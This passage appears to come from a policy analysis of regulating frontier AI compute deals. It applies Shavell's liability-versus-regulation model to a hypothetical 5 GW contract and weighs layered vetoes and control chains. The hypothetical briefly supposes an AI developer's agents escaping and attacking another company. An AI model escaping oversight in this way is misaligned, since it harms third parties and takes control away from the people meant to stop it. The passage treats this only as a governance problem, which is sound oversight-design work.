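| Cost of a wrong no | An honest tenant loses its service | A useful project loses its funding | Customers wait for useful services while machines stand idle |

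### When to act before harm, and when after

Approval comes before any harm, while a lawsuit for damages comes after it. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns most of this into mathematics. Under liability alone, a party chooses how much to spend on care by minimising:

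cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × (harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller)

The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times the full harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%. The accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the developer has assets of $40 billion, and there is a 50% chance that anyone would sue. The safeguard is worth 3% × $100 billion = $3 billion to society, but only 3% × 50% × $40 billion = $0.6 billion to the developer. That is less than its $1 billion cost, so the developer will not buy it. Shavell's later paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), studies parties like this developer, whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they might cause.

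A rule requiring the safeguard would solve the problem for this developer. But if another developer's worst accident would cost only $2 billion, the safeguard would be worth $60 million there, and the same rule would waste most of the money spent on it. Shavell's regulator cannot tell the two developers apart, so it has to set one standard for both, whereas the developers know their own risks.

In his model, using both methods is usually best. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes many of the riskier parties do more than the standard requires. If parties have too few assets, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator should rely on the rule alone.

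Shavell (2012) points out another advantage of judging behaviour afterwards. A court applying a negligence rule examines a party's conduct only if harm occurs, while a regulator usually has to check it even when no harm occurs. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for an activity such as driving, because there are few developers to check.

In the 5 GW deal, liability works best for the exclusivity discount, because the losses are financial, rivals and investors have reason to sue, and a supplier as profitable as Nvidia could pay. The resale needs a rule in advance, because no ordinary victim can sue over damage to national security. Whether liability works for the escaped agents depends on the size of the harm. The company they attacked could sue for its repair costs, but the developer could not pay for a catastrophe. In the lawful build-up, nobody has been harmed yet, so nobody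 can sue.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that rules set in advance can't reliably account for what AI systems will do, since the systems adapt and behave differently in different settings. It argues for more attention to remedies after harm. This is a good reason to keep liability alongside approval, but compensation is of little use for irreversible harm.

One option for very large accidents is strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes it for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with a cap on damages. The cap might make such accidents easier to insure, but in Shavell's formula it has the same effect as a shortage of assets. The developer would ignore any harm above the cap, so someone would still need to set safety rules.

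### How the levels depend on each other

To enforce its approval conditions without relying on the developer, the agency needs contracts that let providers suspend service. Suppose it responds to the escaped agents by ordering a halt to training on the second gigawatt. A provider with terms like CoreWeave's could obey a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. If the agency had authority only over the developer, the provider could not use that ground to switch off the machines, and the agency would have to trust the developer to stop. The agency should therefore check, before approving the first gigawatt, that every provider has agreed to suspend service on its order.

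Package review can reveal commitments that would make a later refusal costly. If the take-or-pay duty for all five steps begins at signing, ending the programme after step two leaves the developer owing $120 billion. If a side letter also obliges the developer to buy back the supplier's shares for $20 billion when the programme ends early, the total rises to $140 billion. An agency that had read only the compute contract would underestimate the pressure to approve later steps. A reviewer who found both terms before signing could insist that neither apply when the agency refuses a step.

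The approval agency also relies on the delivery and meter records that suppliers and utilities keep to enforce their contracts. Package reviewers can use each application for another gigawatt as a date to re-examine the package. If the developer's shares had fallen since signing, the reviewers could check whether the supplier was now overpaying.

### Does anyone control the whole chain?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody is in control of AI. They say people give away control one delegation at a time because they organise the work so that no one is in a position to say no. They consider someone in control only if that person can spot a serious problem, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and would personally suffer for failing to act. At present, the companies build and decide, evaluators can warn but not stop them, governments can regulate only within their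 borders, and no organisation controls the whole chain from compute to deployment.

The paper proposes that several bodies, each with its own means of influence, watch one another, instead of having a single controller. Its first step is only for developers to publish who can stop what. Later, contracts would give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, and laws would eventually make the arrangement last. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if their ideas are adopted.

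The resale supports their argument. The operator can cut off the tenant, the supplier can stop the next shipment and BIS can demand a licence, but no one can reverse the training. The exclusivity discount is closer to a counterexample, because a competition authority could end it, with a court's help if necessary, without controlling anything else in the chain. The argument is strongest for the escaped agents, because under current law the developer is the only party clearly able to stop them at once, and it may not yet understand what they are doing.

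The lawful build-up exposes a gap in the paper's plan. The proposed supervisor could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a highly capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), but not an order for another gigawatt of computing power. The paper also suggests that cloud providers make supervision a condition of access to compute, but acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it.

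One of their tests would still be useful to an approval agency. They count a power to stop as real only after someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. During the first gigawatt, the agency could order 50 megawatts switched off for an hour to see whether the provider's staff and contracts allowed it.

### The case against several vetoes

Critics of layered oversight worry about delay. If three bodies each take 90 days, one after another, the developer waits 270 days. At $5.4 billion per year of delay for 1 GW, the wait costs about $4 billion, compared with $1.3 billion if all three bodies work at the same time.

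Reviews can also trigger further reviews. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) describes how repeated grid studies and shifting upgrade costs can disrupt data-centre schedules. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) finds that data centres cost 40–54% more to build in regions with grid-connection delays. However, the regions with the worst delays also have the highest costs for expanding the energy system, so the delays may not cause the whole difference.

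Approval may get faster with experience. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a way to approve frontier AI, notes that the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Eleven months is still almost four times as long as a 90-day review, and the report calls the burden of regulation "a deep challenge".

Extra vetoes also increase the number of safe steps refused. Suppose three agencies all judge the safety of the third gigawatt, and each catches half the dangerous cases but rejects a tenth of the safe ones. If their errors are independent, 73% of safe cases and 12.5% of dangerous ones pass all three. As before, assume a safe step gains $20 billion and a dangerous one does $100 billion of harm. If the chance of harm is 20%, three vetoes are worth $9.2 billion on average, compared with $4.4 billion for one. If the chance is 5%,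 three vetoes are worth $13.2 billion, less than the $14 billion from approving without any test.

Those figures assume that each agency has its own evidence. If all three relied on the developer's reports, they might miss the same dangers while still making separate mistakes about safe cases. At a 20% chance of harm, three vetoes would then be worth only $1.7 billion, and a single agency would do better.

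The other worry is that nobody takes responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which so many parties share responsibility, control and knowledge that none of them sees the whole risk. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes responsibility being diluted in the same way within organisations and between suppliers and their customers. This can also happen in government, where agencies that share responsibility for a rule could blame one another if it fails. BIS (2026), for example, announced that its remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as evidence of a split between agencies.

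Giving one body all the power would not guarantee that it would act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Each of the three levels could decide a different question, rather than all three holding a veto over the same one. In the 5 GW deal, the competition authority could decide on the exclusivity, BIS on the barred customer, and the approval agency alone on safety. They could share documents and run their reviews at the same time, and a named official could sign each decision. If the developer's agents escaped after an approval, it would be clear who had judged that the developer could contain them.
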